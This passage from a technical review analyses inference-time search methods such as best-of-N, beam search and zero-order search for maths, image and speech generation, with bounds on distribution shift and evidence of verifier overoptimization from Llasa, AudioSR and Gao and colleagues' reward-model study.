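4. Repeat the scoring, pruning and extending until the solutions are finished, for at most 40 rounds.
5. Choose among the 16 finished solutions by weighted best-of-N.

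The *Llasa* speech model also supports beam search over stretches of audio. Beam search becomes greedy step-by-step selection if it keeps only one partial output at each step, and best-of-N if each partial output gets only one continuation.

Several other methods are designed to reduce the errors caused by unreliable early scores. Lookahead search extends each candidate by up to k further steps and uses the score at the end of that extension. Snell and colleagues count this as k + 1 times the computation of beam search. Monte Carlo tree search completes a partial solution, scores the result and passes the score back to the steps that led there, so that later rounds can return to promising branches. Particle methods extend many partial outputs in parallel and resample them at random in proportion to their scores, so a low-scoring output still has some chance of being kept. *Verifier-Guided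 Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a particle method that uses a step score along the way and a separate verifier only on finished solutions.

For diffusion models, where the search is over starting noises, random search is best-of-N. Zero-order search is local. In Ma and colleagues' version, the program draws one random noise as a pivot, then N more at a fixed distance from it. It generates and scores a picture from each, makes the best noise the new pivot and repeats. The method is called zero-order because it uses only the scores and not their gradients, which take a lot of computation to calculate through the whole denoising process. Jin and colleagues applied the idea to audio.

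Ma and colleagues also tested a diffusion counterpart of beam search. It creates variants of partly denoised images by adding fresh noise, denoises them a little further and keeps those with the highest verifier scores. Verifiers are usually designed for clean images, so the method scores a quick estimate of each finished image.

### Why selecting at every step presses harder

Greedy step-by-step selection applies best-of-N's limit, a factor of at most N, separately to every step. If p(sₜ) is the base probability of step t given the steps before it, and q(sₜ) is its probability after selection from N candidates, then q(sₜ) ≤ N·p(sₜ). Multiplying over T steps gives

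q(y) ≤ Nᵀ · p(y)

for the whole output y.

Suppose a ten-step solution gets the highest score at every step, and the base model generates each step one time in four, so it produces the whole solution about once in a million attempts. Best-of-16 and greedy selection from 16 candidates at each step both generate 160 steps per search. Best-of-16 returns the solution at most once in 65,536 searches. Greedy selection returns it 90% of the time, because each step is almost certain to appear among 16 draws.

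If that solution is the only correct one, step-by-step selection has found an answer that best-of-N could not, but if it is nonsense that the verifier happens to score highly, the search has turned a one-in-a-million fault into the normal output. Beirami and colleagues describe the same effect as an exponentially larger effective N, since the search implicitly compares a vast number of complete sequences without generating them all.

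Beam search falls between these cases. If it starts with N candidates and gives each surviving partial output M continuations, it can multiply the probability of a T-step output y by at most N·M^(T−1). The expected number of candidates that match the first step of y is N·p(s₁), and each later round multiplies the expected number of matches by at most M times the probability of the next step. The probability of delivering y can't exceed the expected number of copies of it at the end. With 16 candidates, four continuations and ten steps, the limit is about 4.2 million. It depends far more on the branching at each step than on the number of starting candidates.

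Upper bounds on the KL divergence show the same growth. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) selected text in blocks of 16 tokens. Going from two candidates per block to 16 raised the bound from 2.9 to 27.7 nats and the lowest of the several reward scores from 0.68 to 1.27. *CoDe* (2025) derives the corresponding bound for diffusion. With four candidates, selecting at each of 50 denoising steps gives a bound of 32 nats, and selecting after every tenth step gives 3.2. An operator can therefore adjust the block length to get some control over the shift without changing the verifier. The actual shift may be much smaller than these bounds.

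Unlike best-of-N, a search that prunes can discard every partial solution that could still succeed, and later rounds can't recover one. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows how this risk accumulates. With a 5% chance of such a mistake at each step, a greedy search avoids it for 20 steps only 36% of the time. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one can still succeed, but it also adds hopeless candidates that might score highly by chance. Keeping several partial solutions helps because the search then fails this way only if all of them are hopeless.

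Their analysis assumes independent, normally distributed errors. If the verifier makes similar errors on similar partial solutions, it can overrate several hopeless ones at once, and these can take up several places in the search. Backtracking is another way to escape hopeless partial solutions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves guarantees for a method that occasionally erases generated text, assuming a specific model of the verifier's errors.

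### Guided search on maths problems

In the first large comparison, Snell and colleagues tested their PaLM 2 model and its step verifier on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with few generations, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same amount of compute.

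The results also depended on difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the base model solved them. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two, beam search was consistently better, and on the hardest group no method helped much. Some beam search solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. These look like cases of verifier hacking, which is plausible on easy problems because the base model already finds correct answers and further search mostly finds the verifier's mistakes.

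Choosing the search method by each problem's difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the generations, for example 16 instead of 64. That comparison excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, for which Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per problem. An operator who had to generate those samples would use many times more compute than the method saves.

Yu and colleagues compared guided search with plain repeated sampling on MATH and on GSM8K, the school problems from Cobbe and colleagues' paper. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. One kind of verifier learned from final answers to estimate whether a partial solution would succeed, and the other learned from labels for each step. The search ended with between 1 and 32 complete solutions, and it counted as a success if at least one was correct, a measure called coverage.

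On GSM8K, guided search with the step verifier led plain sampling by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. Plain sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, guided search with the verifier trained on final answers lost its lead at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The comparison favored guided search because it matched the number of finished solutions. For each one, guided search considered eight candidates at every step, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as plain sampling.

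Coverage, however, is the measure least favourable to pruning, because solutions that survive a beam search often share their early steps and therefore their early mistakes, while separate samples make their mistakes independently. Coverage matters directly to someone who can try all 32 solutions against a proof checker or a reliable set of tests. A user who receives one answer and can't check it also depends on how that answer is chosen, so these crossover points don't show when guided search would start to give that user worse answers.

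In 77% to 89% of the cases where DeepSeekMath or Mistral failed under the verifier trained on final answers, the search had discarded a workable partial solution. Yu and colleagues identified workable ones by finishing each partial solution 4 or 16 times and checking for a correct answer, so the exact shares depend on that check. The deficit at 32 solutions was also larger on harder problems. With DeepSeekMath and the same kind of verifier, it grew from 3 points on the easiest level of MATH to 24 on the hardest, and to 33 when the training data left out the hardest level.

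One of their remedies was to draw eight survivors at random from 64 candidates, with higher scores getting better odds, instead of keeping the eight highest-scoring. The most random setting improved the chance of keeping a workable solution by about 6% on MATH and 11% on difficulty levels absent from training. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, as their training labels did, that setting makes the highest-scoring candidate only about 10% more likely to be drawn than the lowest-scoring. Almost random pruning therefore did better than keeping the top eight, probably because the top eight were often variations on one mistake, while a random eight were more diverse.

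Cinquin and colleagues compared the methods more directly for users who want a single answer, running a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and its matching step verifier on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, the better version of beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, although the tree searches generated considerably more text. Methods that always expanded the highest-scoring partial solution, wherever it was in the tree, scored only 46% to 48%.

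At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so even best-of-8 fell about seven points short of perfect selection. Cinquin and colleagues attributed the tree searches' difficulties to the early scores. The verifier's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with correctness near the end of a solution, but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search discards its first candidates based on the least reliable scores, whereas best-of-N can use the final score.

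In the most recent of these comparisons, Joo and Klabjan tested two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, with an off-the-shelf step verifier on four sets of maths problems. With 16 candidates, best-of-N beat step-by-step beam search in six of the eight pairings of generator and problem set and tied in one. With 64, beam search won on all four sets for Phi but none for Qwen. This nearly reverses the pattern Snell and colleagues found, in which guided search did best on small budgets. One possible reason is that the larger search kept 16 partial solutions at a time instead of four, which made it less likely that a few bad scores would remove every good one. Two of the problem sets had only 30 problems each, and many of the differences are small.

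Joo and Klabjan also changed the pruning rule to keep partial solutions that scored well but differed from one another. On MATH, this beat ordinary beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points, with almost no extra running time. Together with the benefit of near-random pruning, this result suggests that a search should avoid filling its beam with similar candidates.

All of these experiments used PaLM 2 or models of at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the models wrote solutions in distinct steps. Newer reasoning models often work through a problem in long, loosely organised text before they answer. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) points out that this makes step-level search difficult to apply, because there are no clear places to stop and score. Best-of-N avoids this difficulty because it needs only finished outputs. In the paper's experiments, however, guided search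 with older 8- and 70-billion-parameter models outperformed majority voting with a 120-billion-parameter reasoning model. That result comes from one kind of commonsense reasoning task, so it is weak evidence about maths or code.

### The same choices for images

A poorly chosen verifier can improve one quality of an image while damaging another. Ma and colleagues ran the image generator FLUX on 200 written prompts, with enough compute to try about 96 noises for each. Random search for a high aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore, a measure of how well the picture matches the prompt, from 0.71 to 0.69. Searching for CLIPScore raised it to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. The side effects were mild, since a language model that graded the pictures on five criteria still gave both sets higher marks than unselected pictures. Its highest mark, 88.2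 out of 100 against 84.3 without search, went to pictures chosen by their average rank under three verifiers. Zero-order search, a local method, reached 87.3 with the same three. Local search had partly relieved the loss of variety in the earlier experiments with class labels, but it brought no advantage for single pictures. On a separate test of whether pictures followed their prompts exactly, the combination did worse than ImageReward, one of its three verifiers, which predicts people's overall preferences. Ma and colleagues blame the aesthetic score, which was part of the combination but irrelevant to that task.

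## Evidence from speech: what the verifier rewards is what comes out

A verifier's side effects are easier to see in speech than in images, because separate programs can measure the words, voice and emotion of the same recording. If a search selects for one, measuring the other two shows what else has changed. In *Llasa* (February 2025), Ye and colleagues searched the outputs of one speech model with several verifiers and search methods.

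### A speech model built like a language model

Llasa is a Llama language model whose vocabulary also contains 65,536 sound tokens, each covering a fiftieth of a second. A separate program, the codec, converts recordings into these tokens and the tokens back into audio. In training, the model learned to predict each sound token in a recording from the recording's text and the sound tokens before it. Ye and colleagues trained versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to 250,000 hours of Mandarin and English speech.

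Many other speech systems add a second model, often a diffusion model, after the language model. Llasa uses only the language model, so its tokens determine the words, the rhythm and the sound of the voice, and a search over token sequences can change all three.

To copy a voice, the program gives the model a short clip of the speaker along with the new text. The main verifier in the search experiments then measures how closely the generated speech resembles the speaker's, a score called speaker similarity. This verifier is a speaker-verification model based on WavLM, a general-purpose speech network.

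### Choosing every half second

With a beam width of 16, Llasa's beam search works like this:

1. Extend each of 16 unfinished recordings by 25 tokens (half a second) in 16 different ways, which makes 256 candidates.
2. Score each candidate's speaker similarity.
3. Keep the 16 most similar.
4. Repeat until the recordings end or reach 2,048 tokens.

Ye and colleagues compared beam search, with 256 candidates per round, to best-of-N with 256 complete readings. Both generate about the same amount of audio, but beam search needs much more scoring. A ten-second clip takes 20 rounds, so the speaker model scores 5,120 candidates instead of 256.

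The test used the 1-billion-parameter model and hard Mandarin sentences from the Seed-TTS-Eval benchmark. Best-of-N raised speaker similarity markedly as N grew, and beam search raised it further with the same number of candidates.

To get accurate words as well as the right voice, the program picked the candidate from the last round that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribed with the fewest errors. Even so, the error rate stayed high, especially with wide beams, and was sometimes higher than with no search.

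Ye and colleagues suspect that selecting for similarity at every step left too little variety. By the last round, the candidates may all share the same early seconds of speech. If those seconds skip a word, every candidate lacks it, and selecting with the recogniser can't restore it. The same problem arises in maths when all the candidate solutions share an early mistake.

Beam search doesn't always damage the words. *Enabling Beam Search for Language Model-Based Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2024) used a version of it to find the token sequences with the highest probability under the speech model itself, with no outside verifier. On two speech models, this gave fewer mispronunciations and a more consistent voice than random sampling. That version was also designed to keep the beams diverse and take account of repetition, so the better result may come from using the model's own probability as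 the score, from the added diversity, or from both.

### Steering only the first two seconds

To fix this, the program selected step by step for only the first two seconds, or four rounds, then let the recordings run to the end and chose among the finished ones. Speaker similarity was still higher than with best-of-N when the program used it to make the final choice. When the program instead chose by Whisper's error count, both similarity and word accuracy improved as the search grew.

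Two seconds are probably enough to judge the voice, because a voice is recognisable from the first few syllables and the model tends to continue in the voice it started with. But a good opening is little help in predicting whether the model will skip a word in the sixth second.

Stopping early also limits how much the speaker verifier can shift the probabilities of recordings. Each round can multiply the probability of a particular recording by up to 16, so the 20 rounds of a ten-second clip can multiply it by up to about 10²⁴, and four rounds by up to 65,536. The starting beams and the final choice add further factors, and the actual shift may be far below either limit.

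These results are for the 1-billion-parameter model trained on all 250,000 hours, with a beam width of 16. Error rates for the two Seed-TTS-Eval Mandarin sets come from a Mandarin recogniser, and the rate for the ordinary Mandarin set is a character error rate instead of a word error rate.

| Test set | Measure | No search | Speaker verifier only | Speaker verifier, then word errors | Real recordings |
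|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | Speaker similarity | 0.669 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.755 |
| Mandarin | Error rate | 1.89% | 1.11% | 0.45% | 1.26% |
| English | Speaker similarity | 0.572 | 0.781 | 0.782 | 0.734 |
| English | Error rate | 3.22% | 2.03% | 1.46% | 2.14% |
| Hard Mandarin | Speaker similarity | 0.638 | 0.773 | 0.750 | none |
| Hard Mandarin | Error rate | 12.13% | 11.30% | 5.24% | none |
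| LibriSpeech (English audiobooks) | Speaker similarity | 0.478 | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.668 |
| LibriSpeech (English audiobooks) | Error rate | 2.47% | 2.37% | 1.62% | 2.15% |

The difference between the two verifiers is clearest on the hard sentences. Selecting for the voice alone raised similarity by 0.135 but barely changed the error rate, from 12.13% to 11.30%. The paper describes this method's error rate as near that of real speech, but it lists no real recordings for the hard set, and 11.30% is much closer to the rate without search. Making the final choice by word errors cut the rate to 5.24% and lowered similarity slightly, from 0.773 to 0.750.

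That drop is small given that the final choice no longer used similarity. About 83% of the similarity gain remained, which suggests that most of the gain came from the first two seconds. On the other three sets, similarity didn't fall. Many finished readings of an easy sentence contain no errors, so the word count may have left several candidates tied. The paper doesn't explain how the program chose among them.

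On the ordinary Mandarin and English sentences, the speaker verifier also reduced word errors by about 40%, even though it doesn't measure words. One plausible reason is that a reading that turns into noise or mumbling loses the voice as well as the words. On hard sentences, a model can easily repeat or swap words in the right voice, and the speaker verifier can't detect those errors.

### Search compared with a larger model

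Search helped more than extra parameters did. Without search, the 8-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 11.09% on the hard sentences, about twice that of the 1-billion-parameter model with both verifiers. Ye and colleagues suggest that training a smaller model and using more compute at inference may sometimes be more efficient.

However, generating 256 readings with the small model takes roughly 32 times as much computation as generating one with the large model. The extra compute also affects the comparison with other systems. The best competing figure on the hard set was 6.83%, from CosyVoice 2, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may not be entirely fair.

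They also say that larger models generally benefit more from search, but their figures give this little support. On the hard sentences, using both verifiers together cut errors by 57% for the 1-billion-parameter model and about 60% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model gained slightly more in similarity.

Splitting long texts into pieces gave the lowest error rate on the hard set, 3.12%, compared with 4.38% for the same 8-billion-parameter model without splitting. Texts of more than 100 characters became two pieces, those of more than 200 became three, and so on.

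Splitting the text can help for the same reason as selecting at every step, since a single recording no longer has to contain good readings of all the pieces. But the program then has to join the pieces, and an error count wouldn't reflect a change of pace or mood at the join.

### Scoring higher than a real voice

On the ordinary Mandarin set, the searched outputs scored 0.818 for speaker similarity, while real recordings scored 0.755. The score for real recordings comes from comparing two sentences by the same person, whose pace, pitch, mood and distance from the microphone vary from one sentence to the next. Synthetic speech can copy these details from the reference clip, which makes it more similar to the clip than the speaker's own next sentence would be.

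The real speaker has the right voice by definition, so a rise from 0.755 to 0.818 can't mean a closer match to that person's voice. The extra similarity might come from the clip's incidental details, or from features of the sound that raise the speaker model's score but that a listener wouldn't notice. The second case would be verifier hacking. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

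When Ye and colleagues used Llasa's codec to convert the real Mandarin recordings into tokens and back, similarity dropped from 0.755 to 0.677, because 50 tokens a second can't preserve every detail of a voice. The token sequences found by search went through the same codec and scored 0.818, which is 0.141 higher than the real recordings did after conversion.

Still, a score above real speech doesn't prove that a search has exploited the verifier. Two competing systems, Seed-TTS and MaskGCT, scored 0.796 and 0.774 on the same set with less compute per sentence. Any system that imitates a clip closely may score higher than the real speaker on this measure, and a search then raises the score further.

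The word error rates need similarly careful interpretation. The searched Mandarin readings had an error rate of 0.45%, against 1.26% for real recordings. People seldom misread a sentence when recording it, so much of the 1.26% is probably the recogniser's mistakes with accents or unclear sounds. A search that goes below that rate is selecting speech that is easy for the recogniser to transcribe, which may be clearer or may be flatter and slower.

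Emotion similarity made the largest jump towards the top of its scale. Ye and colleagues used acted recordings by ten English and ten Mandarin speakers, each performing five emotions, which gave 50 test clips per language. For each emotion, the speaker's longest recording was the prompt and the second longest was the real-speech comparison. Selecting for emotion raised the 1-billion-parameter model's similarity from 0.768 to 0.937 in English and from 0.836 to 0.974 in Mandarin. Real speech scored 0.94 in both languages.

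A recording compared with itself would score 1, so the 0.94 is presumably the similarity between two recordings by the same actor. The Mandarin search outputs matched the prompt more closely than the actor's other recording did. That may please a user who wants one angry sentence, but an audiobook that copied one angry clip so closely in every angry sentence could become monotonous.

Ye and colleagues also report no error rates for the emotion search. They label it as step-by-step selection, without the switch after two seconds that fixed the speaker search. Full step-by-step selection for speaker similarity had resulted in poor word accuracy, so the emotion search may have had the same problem.

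### When the verifier is also the metric

A WavLM speaker model selected the recordings, and a WavLM speaker model also graded their speaker similarity. Whisper Large v3 was likewise used both to select recordings and to measure the English error rate. The gains in speaker similarity and the fall in English errors from 2.03% to 1.46% are therefore what oracle selection would produce. They show that the search can find high-scoring outputs, but they don't test whether the scores are right.

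LibriSpeech provides a better test. The model continued the start of an audiobook recording, and a different recogniser, based on HuBERT, graded the words. The error rate fell from 2.47% without search to 1.62% with both verifiers. Almost all of that drop came from the word verifier, which cut the rate by 32% from the 2.37% reached with the speaker verifier alone. On the English set that Whisper graded itself, the cut was 28%. The test sentences differ, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement carried over to a recogniser that hadn't made the selection. Two recognisers can still score the same kind of speech well, a problem that Yu and Kang studied across recogniser families.

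The Mandarin results are harder to classify because Ye and colleagues don't say whether the search used Whisper or Paraformer, a Mandarin recogniser. They evaluated the results with Paraformer, including those for the hard sentences. Whisper is the only word verifier they name, in their account of the hard-set experiments. If Whisper selected the outputs there, the fall from 11.30% to 5.24% is a second case where the improvement also appears when measured with a different recogniser.

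A model called Emotion2Vec-Plus-Large scored emotion. The paper cites the same family of models as an example of an emotion verifier and names no other, so one model probably both selected the outputs and graded them. The appendix contains rating criteria and test sentences but doesn't confirm this.

Those criteria come from a different experiment, in which a linguistic expert rated the unsearched models on a three-point scale for qualities such as correct intonation in questions and convincing emotion. Larger models and more training data generally raised the ratings. Ye and colleagues report no such ratings for searched outputs, although a listener could have judged whether a voice with a similarity score of 0.818 sounds more like the speaker or just more like the clip. Their demonstration page has recordings of four English texts at search budgets from 1 to 64.

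The study's wording reflects this uncertainty. Its abstract says that more search moves the outputs towards the "preferences" of specific verifiers, which its introduction calls "biases". A different abstract on the demonstration page mentions neither and reports consistent improvements in speech quality. The paper's wording describes the evidence better, because the search reliably raised whichever score it used and human listeners never judged the results.

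### Restoring a recording's high frequencies

Audio super-resolution shows side effects more clearly, because Jin and colleagues measured every set of selected recordings on every scale. They used AudioSR, a diffusion model that fills in missing high frequencies, to extend the upper limit of speech recordings from 4 kHz to 24 kHz. For each of 200 recordings, they generated 120 versions from different random noise samples and kept the one with the highest score.

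One verifier predicted aesthetic quality from the sound alone. A second compared the voice with another recording of the same speaker, and a third measured the word error rate (WER) against the known transcript. Someone restoring an old tape may not have another recording of the speaker or a transcript. Another measure, spectral distance, compared the pattern of frequencies with that of the original full-range recording. Lower is better for both spectral distance and WER.

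| Recordings | Aesthetics | Speaker similarity | WER | Spectral distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before restoration | 4.74 | 0.510 | 12.5% | 3.15 |
| Restored, no search | 4.74 | 0.370 | 26.3% | 1.73 |
| Best aesthetics of 120 | 5.23 | 0.493 | 14.4% | 1.67 |
| Best speaker similarity of 120 | 5.11 | 0.573 | 16.1% | 1.67 |
| Best WER of 120 | 5.05 | 0.463 | 9.9% | 1.70 |
| Best average rank of 120 | 5.20 | 0.540 | 10.6% | 1.67 |

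Selecting with any single verifier gave the best result on that verifier's own scale. The choice of verifier also determined whether restoration made the words easier or harder to recognise. Without search, AudioSR raised the word error rate from 12.5% for the muffled input to 26.3%, probably because it sometimes filled in the wrong consonants. Selecting for aesthetics or speaker similarity reversed much of that increase but still left the speech harder to recognise than before restoration. Only the searches that counted word errors brought the error rate below that of the input.

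Selecting for pleasant sound nearly halves the word errors, probably because a badly failed restoration sounds unpleasant, changes the voice and garbles the words at the same time, so any of the verifiers can reject it. Once those failures are gone, the remaining candidates differ in ways that affect one verifier's score but not another's.

The results for different search sizes fit this explanation. Beyond roughly 8 to 16 candidates, the aesthetics and speaker verifiers stopped improving the word error rate or made it worse, which Jin and colleagues call verifier hacking. By the best-of-N formula, these sizes correspond to a shift of at most 1.2 to 1.8 nats, so the side effect appeared after only a small shift. Even at 120 candidates, both searches had far fewer word errors than a single restoration. An operator who wants accurate words and has only an aesthetics verifier would therefore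 benefit from using it, but with a small N.

Another test used oracle selection, in which the program compared each candidate with the original recording and chose the one with the smallest spectral distance from it. Word errors often rose as the distance fell. A short consonant contributes little to the overall pattern of frequencies, so a candidate can match the original well on average and still turn one word into another. Oracle selection shows the best score the candidates can reach on the measure it uses, but other qualities can still get worse.

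The side effects were smaller when the input determined more of the output. For speech with no frequencies above 8 kHz, the error rate was 11.6% for the input, 13.6% after restoration without search, and between 10.5% and 12.3% with the four searches. All the candidates contain the same frequencies up to 8 kHz, which carry much of the information about the words.

Selection also moved music and sound effects towards what the verifier rewards. For these, Jin and colleagues used the aesthetics model and CLAP, which measures how well a sound matches a written description. With music that stopped at 4 kHz, selecting for aesthetics raised the aesthetics score from 6.57 to 7.05 and the CLAP score from 0.303 to 0.346. Selecting for CLAP raised them to 6.80 and 0.414. An audio-language model wrote the sound-effect descriptions from category names, so selecting sound effects with CLAP favoured those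 that matched that model's captions.

### Choosing by average rank

The last row of the table comes from a rank ensemble, which ranks all 120 candidates under each verifier and returns the one with the best average rank. Suppose one candidate ranks 1st for aesthetics, 70th for speaker similarity and 49th for word errors, an average of 40. Another ranks 9th, 12th and 6th, an average of 9. The ensemble selects the second, although no single verifier would have chosen it.

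Using ranks avoids adding a mark out of ten to an error percentage, but it discards the size of the differences. The step from 9th to 10th counts the same whether the two recordings are almost identical or one of them contains an extra error. Averaging the ranks also doesn't exclude a candidate with one serious fault. A candidate ranked 1st, 1st and 100th averages 34, so it beats one ranked 40th on all three measures.

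The compromise gave up little in these experiments. The ensemble came within 0.03 of the best aesthetics score, 0.033 of the best speaker similarity and 0.7 percentage points of the best error rate. Jin and colleagues also found that its word errors kept falling at sizes where the aesthetics and speaker verifiers had stopped helping. This is expected, because the word error count is one of the three scores in the ensemble. It shows that an ensemble protects the qualities it includes, but it doesn't show what happens to a quality that none of its verifiers measures.

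Spectral distance provides some independent evidence, because none of the four searches in the table used it. It fell from 1.73 without search to 1.67 with the ensemble, an improvement of about 3%. The headline reduction of 46.98% compares the ensemble with the muffled input, and AudioSR achieves most of it without search. A good restoration can differ from the original and still sound right, so a small change in spectral distance doesn't mean listeners would hear a small change. The study used only automatic measures.

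The search method mattered as much as the ensemble. Zero-order search, the local method that moves from one noise to a nearby one, gave almost the same result with every verifier. Its error rates at 4 kHz were between 15.2% and 16.5%. Selecting for low word error gave 15.4%, compared with 9.9% under random search. Its candidates were also more alike. Local search therefore had smaller side effects partly because selection changed the output less overall, including in the intended way.

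The settings may explain some of this. Each round compared only two nearby noises. In the published pseudocode, the search moves to the better of the two even if both are worse than the current noise, and it returns the last one reached. If the experiments followed that procedure, the search could have lost a good early candidate, so the result is weak evidence about local searches that keep the best candidate found.

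### Laughs, sneezes and five candidates

A speech system from 2026 had to satisfy several requirements in one sentence. *Modeling, Scaling, and Decoding* describes an entry from Tencent's speech team in a competition where systems read out a text and add nonverbal sounds, such as a laugh or a yawn, at marked places. There were 16 kinds of sound. For each text, the program generated five candidates and delivered the one with the highest value of

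0.40·L + 0.30·D + 0.20·R + 0.10·Q.

L is a rating by an audio-language model, D is the score from a detector that checks whether the requested sound occurs in the right place, R is the recogniser's word accuracy, and Q is an automatic prediction of audio quality. Before adding the scores, the program rescales each one so that the best of the five candidates gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

This rescaling also means that the candidate with the best audio quality gets the full 0.10 for it and the worst gets nothing, whether the five are nearly identical in quality or one is badly distorted. The weights therefore control how much a candidate's position among the five counts, regardless of the size of the differences.

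The paper compares ways of choosing from the same five candidates. In the last column, a higher score means the detector correctly found more of the requested sounds.

| Choice | Mandarin error rate | English WER | Audio quality | Requested sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 5.743% | 3.148% | 3.157 | 0.542 |
| Random choice of five | 6.311% | 3.277% | 3.161 | 0.581 |
| Audio quality only | 6.012% | 3.480% | 3.229 | 0.543 |
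| Sound detector only | 5.977% | 2.792% | 3.102 | 0.591 |
| All four scores | 5.012% | 2.194% | 3.221 | 0.589 |

A random choice from five candidates is statistically the same as a single sample, so the difference between the first two rows is a rough estimate of the noise. That difference is 0.57 points for Mandarin errors, 0.13 for English errors, 0.004 for audio quality and 0.039 for requested sounds.

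By that standard, choosing by the combined score clearly reduced English errors and slightly improved audio quality. It showed no advantage beyond the noise for requested sounds, scoring 0.589 against 0.581 for a random choice. Choosing by the detector alone lowered audio quality by 0.055, well beyond the noise, and its gain in requested sounds may not be real. Choosing by audio quality alone seems to have increased English errors, but only by slightly more than the noise.

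The Mandarin improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. Elsewhere, *Modeling, Scaling, and Decoding* gives an error rate of 5.098% for the system just before adding the choice among five, which leaves an improvement of less than 0.1 points. The corresponding English rate is 2.597%, so the improvement there is still 0.4 points.

With only five candidates, the search can shift the outputs by at most 0.81 nats, which limits both the benefits and the side effects. Most of these measurements come from the same scores used to select the outputs, but the competition's official evaluation added separate ratings from a Gemini model and human listeners. The Gemini model rated the full system slightly below the organisers' baseline (72.94 against 73.96), while the listeners rated it slightly above (2.997 against 2.893). The system also differed from the baseline in its model and training,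 so neither result isolates the effect of choosing among five candidates.

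## How many candidates to draw: evidence from text

The operator has to choose N, and a larger value isn't always better. In the audio restoration experiments, word errors stopped falling with two of the verifiers after 8 to 16 candidates. Researchers can trace such turning points more closely in text, because a program can mark maths answers and run tests on code with little effort. That makes it practical to draw hundreds or thousands of candidates per problem.

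### A peak at 400 solutions

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues published an early curve of accuracy against number of candidates, using grade-school maths problems. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on about 1,000 test problems rose as the number of candidate solutions per problem increased to 400, then started to fall. They argue that a larger search is more likely to find "adversarial" solutions that fool the verifier, and that this risk eventually outweighs the benefit.

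Another of their results makes the explanation plausible. A verifier much smaller than the generator still worked well. They took this as a sign that verifiers may rely on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that matches such cues by accident.

In most of their tests they drew only 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit for a quarter of the compute needed to reach peak accuracy. They also took a vote among several of the highest-ranked solutions to choose the final answer, so that one overrated solution could not decide it alone.

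### A gold model in place of people

A program can mark a maths answer, but a person has to judge whether a reply to an open-ended request is good. A full quality curve would need a very large number of such judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by letting a large reward model stand in for the people:

1. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the intended quality. They called it the "gold" model.
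2. A generator wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. They trained smaller reward models, the "proxies", on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They ran best-of-N with a proxy as the verifier and had the gold model grade the winners.

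The proxy's score kept rising with N, while the gold score rose and then fell. Measured from the base model's average, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, calculated with the best-of-N formula given earlier. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

If β were zero, quality would keep growing with the square root of the KL divergence. This is roughly what happens when the verifier's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, the decline they measured must come from errors of another kind.

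R peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β). If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the search has achieved a fraction 2x − x² of the largest possible gain. The table applies this formula to a curve that peaks at N = 400, a figure taken from the maths result for illustration.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 59% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 84% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 98% |
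| 400 | 4.99 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 83% |

The curve is very flat near its peak, so drawing 100 candidates instead of 400 loses only 2% of the gain. Drawing too many also does little harm to quality here, although it wastes a lot of compute. With other verifiers, quality can fall much more abruptly, as in the earlier worked example of rise and fall.

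Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran a search with 60,000, and the results agreed with the formula's prediction. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it, but it comes from one family of models.

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and both constants changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, though less smoothly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much new data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times did not.

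The generator's size had less effect on where the gold score peaked. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from search than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The best N may therefore depend more on the verifier than on the generator, although two generator sizes are weak evidence. The KL divergence at which best-of-N peaks also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which used far more KL divergence to reach the same quality.

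Because the gold model is synthetic, the experiment doesn't show how well any of these models matches human judgment. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate a response, the experiment counts it as good. Such shared errors could easily occur, since all the reward models had the GPT-3 architecture, and they would make the decline appear later or milder than it is. The gold model also labelled every pair consistently, while people disagree with each other and with their own earlier labels.

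### The same experiment with newer models

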